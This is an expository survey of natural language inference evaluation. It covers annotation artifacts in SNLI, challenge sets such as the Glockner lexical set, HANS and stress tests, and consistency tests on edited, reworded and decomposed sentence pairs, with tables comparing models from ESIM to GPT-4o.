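Hypotheses written to fit a given label contain clues to that label even when a language model writes them. Proebsting and Poliak used the original SNLI instructions to have the 2023 language models GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral write hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises and for its evaluation premises. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled between 86 and 96 percent of the machine-written test hypotheses, compared with 72 percent of the human-written ones.

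The models used a narrower set of strategies than the crowd workers. GPT-4 wrote the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict a caption in which people were doing something else, and Mistral did the same with "sitting on a bench". A simple classifier with a vocabulary of ten words scored above 60 percent on each machine-written set, but on SNLI it did barely better than always guessing the most common label. The researchers checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3 percent of GPT-4's labels and 92.7 percent of SNLI's, so poor labels do not explain the difference for GPT-4.

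Hypotheses written by people and by GPT-4 share some patterns that predict the label. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on human-written SNLI scored 88 percent on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI. GPT-4 may have learned these patterns from SNLI during training, although its hypotheses share few words with the human ones for the same premises. The patterns may also come from the wording of the instructions, which the workers and the models both received.

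This matters for systems like UnitedSynT5, which trained partly on machine-written hypotheses. A different model wrote those hypotheses, so the figures for GPT-4 do not apply to them directly. But the filtering would not have removed such clues, because a second model can easily agree with the intended label when the hypothesis gives it away.

Machine-written test sets would also remove the lower bound. If a hypothesis-only model labels 96 percent of a test set correctly, a full model could score 93 percent without labelling any of the remaining 4 percent correctly.

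## Challenge sets built around a single kind of inference

A model that uses both sentences can still compare them crudely, for example by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. That rule fails on few SNLI pairs, so a model that follows it loses little accuracy on the test set.

Researchers look for such rules with challenge sets. They write new pairs, usually from templates or by editing existing sentences, so that every pair requires one known kind of inference or so that one suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. They then test models already trained on the ordinary data. A low score points to a particular weakness, which is harder to identify with a dataset like ANLI, whose writers looked for anything that fooled a model. But a challenge set doesn't show how often such pairs occur in ordinary text, and a model may fail it for a reason its designers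 did not anticipate.

### One-word changes to SNLI captions

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made hypotheses by replacing one word or short noun phrase in premises from SNLI's training set. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction under SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same picture. In another pair, "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy."

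Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, with a median of about 150 training examples per word, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure. The researchers also dropped replacements that produced rare word sequences, as would happen if "Syria" replaced "Jordan" in a caption about Michael Jordan. Three crowd workers then checked each pair. The finished set has 8,193 pairs, and the researchers estimate that people would get 94.1 percent of them right, compared with 87.7 percent on SNLI.

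The models did much worse on the new pairs. All of them were trained on SNLI, and three were also trained on SNLI combined with either MultiNLI or SciTail, a smaller dataset made from science exams.

| System | SNLI test (%) | New set (%) | New set, MultiNLI added (%) | New set, SciTail added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention (DAM) | 84.7 | 51.9 | 65.8 | 49.0 |
| Residual encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 | 60.1 |
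| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 74.9 | 67.7 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | not tested | not tested |
| WordNet lookup | not tested | 85.8 | not applicable | not applicable |

KIM is ESIM with added information from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words with their synonyms, opposites and categories. It beats ESIM by less than one point on SNLI and by 17.9 points on the new set. The added word knowledge barely changes accuracy on the SNLI test set but has a large effect on very similar sentences. The lookup in the last row is a fixed, untrained rule that picks a label from the WordNet relation between the original word and its replacement.

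KIM does better because it is given the relation between the two words. The other networks have to infer it from word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. "Fifth" and "sixteenth" have similar vectors, although they exclude each other. DAM does not adjust its vectors during training, and its accuracy on contradictions fell from 46.2 percent for the least similar word pairs measured to 20.2 percent for the most similar.

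ESIM does adjust its vectors, but it needs examples. It got 40.2 percent of the test pairs right when the training data had no contradictions with the original word in the premise and the replacement in the hypothesis. With one to four such contradictions it got 70.6 percent right, and with a hundred or more, 98.5 percent. Glockner and colleagues conclude that the network can learn word relations, but very inefficiently.

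The results by category show the same dependence on what the captions happen to contain.

| Category and example | Pairs | DAM (%) | ESIM (%) | Residual encoder (%) | KIM (%) | WordNet lookup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms (loves, dislikes) | 1,147 | 41.6 | 70.4 | 58.2 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| Antonyms from WordNet (sitting, standing) | 706 | 55.1 | 74.6 | 67.9 | 78.8 | 94.5 |
| Cardinal numbers (five, seven) | 759 | 53.5 | 75.5 | 53.1 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
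| Ordinal numbers (fifth, 16th) | 663 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
| Nationalities (Greek, Italian) | 755 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 613 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
| Colors (red, blue) | 699 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Drinks (lemonade, beer) | 731 | 52.9 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Rooms (kitchen, bathroom) | 595 | 59.2 | 69.4 | 63.4 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
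| Materials (stone, glass) | 397 | 65.2 | 89.7 | 79.9 | 98.7 | 75.3 |
| Vegetables (tomato, potato) | 109 | 43.1 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 79.8 | 86.2 |
| Instruments (harmonica, harp) | 65 | 96.9 | 90.8 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 67.7 |
| Planets (Mars, Venus) | 60 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 894 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 86.1 | 92.1 | 70.5 |

Photo captions often mention colors but rarely planets. The high scores on synonyms do not by themselves show that a model has learned that "joyful" means "happy", because a model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences are nearly identical would also get those pairs right.

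The overall scores need careful interpretation because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A system that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4 percent, higher than any system in the first table. Much of the difference between systems could therefore come from how readily they label two nearly identical sentences contradictory. That can't be the whole explanation, because ESIM recognizes 96.1 percent of the color contradictions but only 21.0 percent of those with ordinal numbers.

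Other networks trained on SNLI have different weaknesses. Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018), in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders*, tested InferSent, which scored 65.6 percent overall, the same as ESIM. InferSent got 77.2 percent of the country pairs right, compared with 25.4 percent for ESIM, but only 49.4 percent of the cardinal numbers, compared with 75.5 percent for ESIM.

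### HANS and its three heuristics

The Glockner set tests knowledge of words. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests whether a model uses sentence structure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed it to detect three rules of thumb, or heuristics, each a special case of the one before:

- The lexical overlap heuristic accepts any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. It wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" given "The doctor was paid by the actor."
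- The subsequence heuristic accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. Given "The doctor near the actor danced", it wrongly accepts "The actor danced."
- The constituent heuristic accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. Given "If the artist slept, the actor ran", it wrongly accepts "The artist slept."

HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 pairs each. A heuristic gives the right answer on pairs from half of the templates and the wrong answer on the rest. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something odd. HANS combines neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment, because the difference between them was often unclear for these sentences. Random guessing between the two labels would score 50 percent.

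McCoy and colleagues trained their models on MultiNLI, so their HANS results apply to SNLI only by analogy, though the analogy is close. They found 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, a ratio of about 8 to 1. Gururangan and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about 22 to 1 for SNLI hypotheses that use only words from the premise, so SNLI probably encourages the heuristic at least as strongly as MultiNLI does.

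| Model | MultiNLI test (%) | Entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent (%) | Non-entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

A model that always answered "entailment" would score 100 percent on the entailed pairs and zero on the others, and DAM, ESIM, SPINN and BERT all come close to that. SPINN, which builds up each sentence along its grammatical tree, does slightly better than DAM and ESIM. BERT scored 39 percent on non-entailed pairs in which the premise joins two nouns with "and", but zero when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors." The 2015 models had the same kind of trouble with the hypothesis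 that a soup bowl prepares a woman.

HANS is also hard for crowd workers, who averaged 76 percent, while three linguists averaged 97 percent. The crowd workers were right on 75 percent of the entailed pairs and 77 percent of the others, so they showed no sign of the models' bias towards entailment. They were fairly careful workers, since McCoy and colleagues had excluded 105 of the 200 participants for missing at least one very simple control question.

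### Stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) started from 100 mistakes made by a strong MultiNLI model. Misleading word overlap was the most common apparent cause, in 29 of the mistakes. They then automatically generated six large tests and ran six models trained on MultiNLI on them. These models scored between 63.5 and 74.2 percent on the ordinary development set.

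| Test | What the test contains | Lowest and highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | One word replaced by its opposite | 6.3–36.4 |
| Numbers | Changed quantities, "more than", "less than" | 21.2–31.3 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 47.2–58.3 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 39.5–52.4 |
| Length | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 48.0–63.7 |
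| Spelling | One misspelled word in the hypothesis | 51.1–68.3 |

The added phrases are always true, so they leave the correct label unchanged. Naik and colleagues chose "and false is not true" because they expected "not" to push models towards contradiction. The models instead answered "neutral" more often, probably because the extra words made the two sentences less similar, and wrong "contradiction" answers did not become more common.

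### Gaps in the training data

The models may have done poorly on these pairs only because they never saw such pairs in training. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) propose a way to check this in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They train a model on the ordinary data, continue training it on a small number of challenge examples, and test it again on both kinds of pair. If the challenge score rises to match the ordinary score, and the ordinary score doesn't fall, the original data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model probably can't handle such pairs. If the ordinary score falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has clues that the other lacks.

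They applied this to five of the stress tests, and the results varied by test. After training on 100 examples, ESIM closed more than 90 percent of the gap on word overlap and negation while staying accurate on MultiNLI. Training on the spelling and length examples made little difference. On the numbers test, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell substantially.

A network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentences, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Three hand-written rules score above 80 percent on the numbers test. For instance, about a third of the test's hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those are neutral. Challenge sets can have artifacts of their own, so a high score on one is no safer to interpret than a high score on SNLI.

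Quick recovery after a little extra training can also be shallow. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent network on the ordinary data plus a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" attached. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4 to 68.9 percent, close to its ordinary score. When they changed the phrase to "green is not red", it scored 49.0 percent, because it had only learned to ignore the first phrase.

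Retraining on HANS-like pairs had more mixed results. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 of them to MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100 percent. To test whether it had merely learned the templates, they left some constructions out of the added data. BERT still correctly rejected 98 percent of hypotheses taken from clauses after verbs like "said", although the non-entailed additions did not include that construction. But it got none of the passive sentences right when the only passives added had the opposite label.

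The same method would be of little use on the Glockner set, because a model could score well just by learning to answer "contradiction". However, ESIM's accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant training examples, which fits the explanation based on missing data.

These experiments are evidence against the conclusion that neural networks can't learn such inferences, but they give less reason to trust a high benchmark score. A model that fails because of a gap in its training data still gets these inferences wrong, and a test set from the same source usually has the same gap, so a high score on it can't reveal those errors.

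### Different training runs, different results

HANS scores also depend heavily on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the final classification layer. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the MultiNLI development set. On the non-entailed pairs that test the lexical overlap heuristic, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent. On pairs where the hypothesis swapped subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

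BERT's score of zero on swapped sentences in the original HANS results is therefore one outcome from a wide range, and a comparison between two models that were each trained once may reflect luck. The general finding that BERT does poorly on non-entailed pairs is more reliable, since the average run scored 28 percent on those pairs for lexical overlap, 13 percent for constituents and 5 percent for subsequences, all far below chance. Models within about a point of each other on MultiNLI also differed by tens of points on who did what to whom, so a benchmark score can reveal little about how a model handles sentence structure.

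### Larger pretrained models

The 2018 and 2019 failures come mostly from models that score below 90 percent on SNLI. Larger pretrained models do much better, though the improvement is greater on some inferences than on others.

Pretrained models have largely solved the Glockner set. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, report 92.2 percent for BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, and 94.8 percent for a large version of MT-DNN, a multi-task model based on BERT. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1 percent. These models were trained on MultiNLI, while ESIM scored 65.6 percent when trained on SNLI alone, so part of the gain may come from the different data. But adding MultiNLI raised ESIM's score only to 74.9 percent, and most of the remaining gain is probably due to pretraining on large amounts of text, where countries and planets are often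 mentioned.

Progress on HANS has been slower. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned models of different sizes on MultiNLI with two training programs. Four small versions of BERT, with between 4 and 42 million parameters, stayed within about two points of chance on HANS. BERT-base scored 54 percent with one program and 69 percent with the other, although its MultiNLI accuracy was about 84 percent both times. BERT-large scored 72 and 78 percent, and RoBERTa-large scored 80 and 82. Longer fine-tuning also raised HANS scores but barely changed the larger models' MultiNLI scores.

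RoBERTa-large, the model behind many of the SNLI scores of 92 and 93 percent, scores 80 to 82 percent overall on HANS. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the HANS pairs. If RoBERTa-large accepts nearly all of these, as other models do, it rejects only about 60 to 64 percent of the hypotheses it should reject.

Chien and Kalita's results for each construction show where errors remained in 2019. The table compares these results with the original BERT-base results on non-entailed pairs.

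| Construction in the non-entailed pair | BERT-base, original HANS results (%) | BERT-large (%) | MT-DNN-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Passive premise, active hypothesis | 0 | 29.8 | 62.5 |
| "The managers near the scientist shouted" | 6 | 67.3 | 66.8 |
| Clause after "said that" and similar verbs | 22 | 90.3 | 34.2 |
| "Probably" and similar adverbs | 8 | 34.6 | 9.3 |
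| "The managers heard the secretary resigned" | 2 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Main clause after an "unless" clause | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One of two clauses joined by "or" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two large models no longer had trouble with simple swaps of subject and object. But when a premise joined two alternatives with "or", both models accepted almost every hypothesis that stated one of them as fact. They also still accepted "The managers heard the secretary" when the premise was that the managers heard she had resigned. The differences between the two models are less certain because HANS scores vary so much between runs.

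BERT-large also scored lower on the stress tests than on MultiNLI, averaging 77.2 percent compared with 85.8 percent. The gap was almost the same for the earlier model ESIM, which averaged 68.4 percent on the stress tests and 76.8 percent on MultiNLI.

BERT fine-tuned in the usual way still fails on HANS much as it did in 2019. *UNMASK* (2026), which compares methods for removing shortcuts from text classifiers, reports that BERT with standard training scored 9.5 percent on non-entailed pairs for lexical overlap, 1.4 percent for subsequences and 5.3 percent for constituents. BERT's overall HANS score was 52.4 percent, and the best method raised it to 65.0. The improvement since 2019 has come mainly from larger models and more pretraining.

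## Tests of consistency on edited, reworded and decomposed pairs

HANS and the other challenge sets score each answer separately, so they can't show whether a model's answers to related pairs are consistent. Consistency tests compare those answers. A system that draws inferences should change its answer when an edit changes what follows from the premise, and keep it when only the wording changes. If it labels a whole hypothesis as entailed, it should also label each claim included in that hypothesis as entailed.

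### Edits that change the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit 2,500 SNLI pairs, changing as little as possible to make a different label correct. For each of the two labels a pair did not have, one edit changed only the hypothesis and another changed only the premise. Three other workers then checked each edited pair, and the researchers resolved disagreements among them. About 9 percent of the data failed these checks.

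One premise describes an older man with glasses, which contradicts the hypothesis "The man has no glasses." Workers changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and "The man wears bifocals" for neutral. In another pair, the premise describes a man standing on a river bank, and the hypothesis "He is fishing" is neutral. A worker edited the premise to give the man "only a camera", which made the pair a contradiction.

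The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on different mixtures of original and edited pairs.

| Training pairs | Original test pairs (%) | Edited premises (%) | Edited hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with edited premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with edited hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Full SNLI training set | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

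The model in the last row matters most because it scores above 90 percent on ordinary pairs. Its accuracy fell 36 points when workers edited the premise and 16 points when they edited the hypothesis.

BERT still used the premise. A model that ignored the premise would get both edits wrong wherever it had the original right, and exactly one edit right everywhere else. With 90.4 percent accuracy on the originals, such a model would score about (1 − 0.904)/2, or 5 percent, on the edited premises, whereas BERT scored 54.3 percent. RoBERTa scored higher, at 73 percent, on Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, but it is a stronger model, and those edits were written by a researcher rather than crowd workers.

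The same arithmetic applies to hypothesis-only models. A recurrent network trained on all the SNLI hypotheses scored 69.0 percent on the original pairs and 15.4 percent on those with edited premises, far below the 34.6 percent for always choosing the most common label. The edits change every label but leave the hypotheses alone, so the model gives the same answers as before, and any hypothesis-only model that does well on the originals must do badly on the edits. The expected score for this one is (1 − 0.69)/2, or 15.5 percent.

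On the edited hypotheses, the same network scored 53.2 percent, so many of them still contain clues to their labels, probably because workers again wrote them to fit a label. These clues may partly explain why BERT did better on edited hypotheses than on edited premises. They may also explain why training on edited hypotheses prepared BERT for the original pairs about as well as training on half as many originals. Kaushik and colleagues write that models trained on edited data fail on the originals, but in their NLI results this is true only of models trained on edited premises.

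Edited premises can have artifacts too. When workers made a premise neutral, "person", "near" and "something" were among the words they inserted most often, probably to make it vaguer. Some edits are strained. To make "A tall person on a bike" follow from a caption about an exhausted cyclist, one worker added that she was in a competition "for people above 7 ft". But odd wording probably doesn't explain most of BERT's losses. When the researchers trained BERT to tell edited pairs from originals, it scored 64.8 percent for edited premises and 69.7 percent for edited hypotheses, close to the 66.7 percent it would get by always guessing "edited". Wrong labels may account for some of the losses, but the researchers don't report how accurately people label the finished pairs.

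### Contrast sets

Accuracy on edited pairs can hide cases where a model labels the original correctly but the edit incorrectly. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a stricter measure called consistency. Experts, preferably the people who built the dataset, make small edits to a test example that usually change its label, and the edited versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every edited version correctly, and in the published scores it must also label the original correctly.

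The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets. They use SNLI to illustrate the gaps they want to fill, but none of the ten is an NLI dataset. The closest to NLI is PERSPECTRUM, in which a model decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. RoBERTa scored 90.3 percent on its original test set and 85.7 percent on the edited examples, and was consistent on 78.8 percent of the sets. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the three figures were 86.1, 71.1 and 59.0 percent.

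Contrast consistency is nearly always lower than accuracy, because a set counts as correct only if the model gets every pair in it right. A model that got 90 percent of pairs right and made its errors at random would get all three pairs in a set right only 73 percent of the time. A low consistency score therefore needs to be compared with the score expected from accuracy alone.

The BERT model trained on all of SNLI labelled 54.3 percent of the edited SNLI premises correctly. Each original has two edited premises, and contrast consistency requires labelling both correctly, so the model's contrast consistency on this data is at most 54.3 percent.

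Gardner and colleagues add that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model's rule is wrong near some example, but passing can't show that the rule is right, because no one can write every possible edit.

### Contrast sets made by software

Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, made contrast sets for SNLI automatically, using a hand-built computer grammar of English to change the tense or structure of sentences. They then tested RoBERTa-large, which they had fine-tuned on SNLI and which scored 92.8 percent on the ordinary development set.

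| Change | Correct label afterwards | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is … who" added to both sentences | Unchanged | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Both sentences made passive | Unchanged | 95.0 | 92.2 |
| "May" added to the premise | Neutral | 95.9 | 5.4 |
| Premise in the future, hypothesis in the past | Neutral | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| Premise in the past, hypothesis in the future | Neutral | 95.8 | 30.3 |

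RoBERTa did well on the changes that leave the label alone. But it rarely gave the right label when a change left the answer open, as when "Alice may be driving a car" doesn't settle whether Alice is playing the piano. Some of the intended labels are doubtful, because software assigned them by rule. For instance, if Alice died in the past, she will not be eating in the future, so that pair is still a contradiction. But three experts agreed with 76 percent of the labels for changes of this kind, so bad labels can't explain RoBERTa's scores of 4 or 5 percent.

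A gap in the training data is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues found that only 0.6 percent of the MultiNLI sentences they could analyse contained "may", and that no pairs combined the future with the past. Photo captions probably use these forms even less. After also training on transformed pairs, RoBERTa scored 99.9 percent on the pairs with "may", but it may have learned only to label a pair neutral when the premise contains "may". The grammar could transform only a fifth of SNLI pairs, so the results may not apply to longer or more complicated captions.

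Language models can also write the edits, but a classifier's score then depends heavily on which model wrote them. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), a classifier that labeled 86.3 percent of the original SNLI pairs correctly scored 57.4 percent on edits by GPT-3.5 and 80.6 percent on edits by GPT-4o. Because the classifier was the same, the difference comes from the edits. GPT-3.5 may have written harder ones, or more of its edits may have failed to produce the intended label.

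### Changes of wording only

*Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models keep their answers when sentences are reworded but the meaning stays the same. Its pairs come from the early Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, which label each pair only "entailed" or "not entailed". A language model reworded the premise, the hypothesis or both, and crowd workers kept the versions that were grammatical and close in meaning. The researchers then checked the labels by hand and removed the 4 percent of pairs in which a small shift in meaning had changed the correct label. This left 1,126 reworded pairs.

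| Model | Accuracy, original wording (%) | Accuracy, new wording (%) | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 54.0 | 54.7 | 15.3 |
| Recurrent network | 51.6 | 51.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 83.8 | 82.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-3 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 10.1 |

GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, was given no worked examples, and the other models were trained on MultiNLI. Accuracy barely changed because the models switched from right to wrong answers about as often as from wrong to right. RoBERTa changed 5.5 percent of its correct answers and 20.9 percent of its incorrect ones.

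Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, ran a similar test on SNLI and other datasets. Six models fine-tuned on MultiNLI labelled between 84.4 and 88.9 percent of 10,000 SNLI pairs correctly. For each pair that a model labelled correctly, another language model wrote five rewordings of the hypothesis. The researchers kept a rewording only if the tested model judged that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. Two people checked 100 rewordings sampled from all the datasets and judged 99 percent equivalent to the original.

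The models changed their answer for at least one of the five rewordings on 13.4 to 23.7 percent of the SNLI pairs, and RoBERTa-large did so on 15.0 percent. Its rate per rewording is therefore between 3 percent, if only one of the five changed the answer each time, and 15 percent, if all five did. Verma and colleagues' figure of 5.5 percent for RoBERTa's correct answers is within this range. On MultiNLI, which it was trained on and labelled with 90.6 percent accuracy, RoBERTa-large changed its answer for at least one rewording on 11.6 percent of pairs. A model fine-tuned on SNLI would probably do about as well on SNLI, though Arakelyan and colleagues did not test one.

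These label changes are hard to attribute to bad rewordings, because the model had classified the two hypotheses as having the same meaning but still gave them different labels for the same premise.

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) explains why accuracy alone can't reveal this weakness. A model that scores 80 percent might fail a fifth of the problems however people phrase them, or it might fail a fifth of the phrasings of every problem. To separate these cases, let θ be the share of phrasings of a problem that the model gets right. The chance that two random phrasings are both right or both wrong is

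E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²],

where E is the average over problems. At 90 percent accuracy, this is 1 if the model gets every phrasing of a problem either right or wrong, and 0.82 if its errors are spread evenly over all problems. A score of 82 percent may look high, but at this accuracy it is the lowest possible.

### Splitting a hypothesis into parts

A typical SNLI hypothesis combines several claims. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split hypotheses into atomic statements, or atoms, which each express one claim, and tested whether a model's answers about the atoms fit its answer about the whole. The method needs no gold labels. Its three rules are:

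1. If the premise entails the hypothesis, it must entail every atom.
2. If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one atom.
3. If the hypothesis is neutral, at least one atom must be neutral, and the premise must not contradict any of them.

In one SNLI premise, two young men have climbed a tree, and one of them is holding a white helmet. The hypothesis is "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee", and the gold label is neutral. The researchers label the hypothesis's atoms, shortened here, as follows.

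| Atom | Label given the premise |
|---|---|
| There are two people | Entailment |
| The two people are brothers | Neutral |
| People are climbing | Entailment |
| People are climbing a tree | Entailment |
| The climbing has a purpose | Neutral |
| The purpose is to get something | Neutral |
| The thing they want is a Frisbee | Neutral |
| The thing they want is "down" | Not valid |

The last atom is based on a misreading of "get down", so the researchers exclude it. The other seven satisfy the third rule, because four are neutral and the premise contradicts none. A model would break that rule if it labeled the hypothesis neutral but "The two people are brothers" a contradiction. It would break the first rule if it labeled the hypothesis entailed but the Frisbee atom neutral. If it labeled the hypothesis a contradiction, it would also have to label at least one atom a contradiction.

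The experiment used 1,000 random pairs from the SNLI test set. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, wrote 3,263 atoms for them. Six language models, none fine-tuned for this experiment, labelled the pairs after seeing 12 worked examples from SNLI. Each model also decided which atoms follow from the hypothesis, and the researchers checked its consistency only on the atoms it accepted.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Consistency when right (%) | Consistency when wrong (%) |
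|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 80.9 | 85.9 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 46.9 |

GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate model, but GPT-4o was more consistent. The accuracy gap of 1.3 points could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000, while the consistency gap of 3.9 points is probably real. If an answer must be both correct and consistent with the atoms to count, GPT-4o's score falls from 88.5 to 79.3 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 89.8 to 77.9 percent.

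All six models were less consistent on the pairs they got wrong, by 15 to 47 points, so inconsistency is a useful warning of error. Judging from these figures, Llama 3 70B mislabeled the whole pair about 42 percent of the time when it contradicted itself, compared with 7 percent when its answers were consistent. But GPT-4o was still consistent on three-quarters of the pairs it got wrong. Some of those answers may be defensible readings that differ from the gold label.

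Srikanth and Rudinger also derived the overall label from a model's labels for the atoms. For all six models, these derived labels were less accurate, at 74.9 to 84.8 percent, than the labels the models gave when asked about the whole hypothesis. A model that reached its overall answer by judging each part correctly should have done equally well both ways. However, the atoms may be harder to judge because they often use wording rare in SNLI, such as "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich".

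### Inconsistency caused by the test

Some of the measured inconsistency comes from the atoms and rules. In one pair, a man cycles along a paved trail in the premise and rides on the sidewalk in the hypothesis. GPT-4o reasonably answered neutral. It then failed to accept that "The thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk" follows from the hypothesis, so that atom was left out of the check. It labeled all the remaining atoms entailed, which broke the third rule. Of 50 inconsistent cases examined, six involved a mistake of this kind. Missing atoms were rarer, affecting only one hypothesis in a separate sample of 50.

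Captions are also unusually easy to split into atomic statements. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports that representing sentences as networks of these statements lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI and by 14 points on ANLI, whose premises are longer and more detailed.

The second rule also has a logical flaw. Suppose the premise is that a man stands still and watches a woman dance, and the hypothesis is that the man is dancing. The atoms "There is a man" and "Someone is dancing" both follow from the premise. They contradict it only when they describe the same person, and splitting the sentence can lose that connection. Srikanth and Rudinger found that this loss caused some inconsistencies. It may be one reason GPT-4o was least consistent, at 79.2 percent, on pairs it labeled contradictions.

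A high consistency score can also be misleading, because a model that answered "entailment" to every question would never break a rule but would get only about 36 percent of these pairs right.

### The same fact in different situations

Another test measured whether a model judges the same claim reliably in different situations. It used δ-SNLI, a dataset that starts from neutral SNLI pairs and adds a sentence making the hypothesis more or less likely. When the added sentence said that people's long legs stepped across several logs at once, several models failed to judge that the people were more likely to be tall. All of them got this right when the sentence said the people could easily touch the top of a train.

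To measure consistency, the researchers grouped 1,761 examples by the atom that the added sentence affects most, which gave 349 distinct claims. They calculated how often a model answered two examples about the same claim both correctly or both incorrectly. Scores ranged from 74.5 percent for Llama 3 8B to 88.7 percent for GPT-4o, and the researchers conclude that all the models could improve.

Accuracy almost entirely explains these scores. If a model has accuracy p and its errors fall at random across groups of n examples, its expected score is 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n). The groups average about five examples, and with n = 5 the formula gives 74.5 percent for Llama 3 8B and 89.0 percent for GPT-4o. For all eight models tested, the result is within half a point of the reported score. The scores are therefore no evidence that the models understand some claims reliably and others not at all.

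### How consistent people are

Any sentence entails itself, and if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (2018) used sentences from SNLI's training set to test whether three networks trained on SNLI follow these rules. One recurrent network failed to predict that a sentence entails itself 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for ESIM and 0.09 percent for DAM. None of the three always treated contradiction as symmetric. DAM's near-perfect result on the first rule is weak evidence of understanding, because the lexical overlap heuristic is enough to pass that test.

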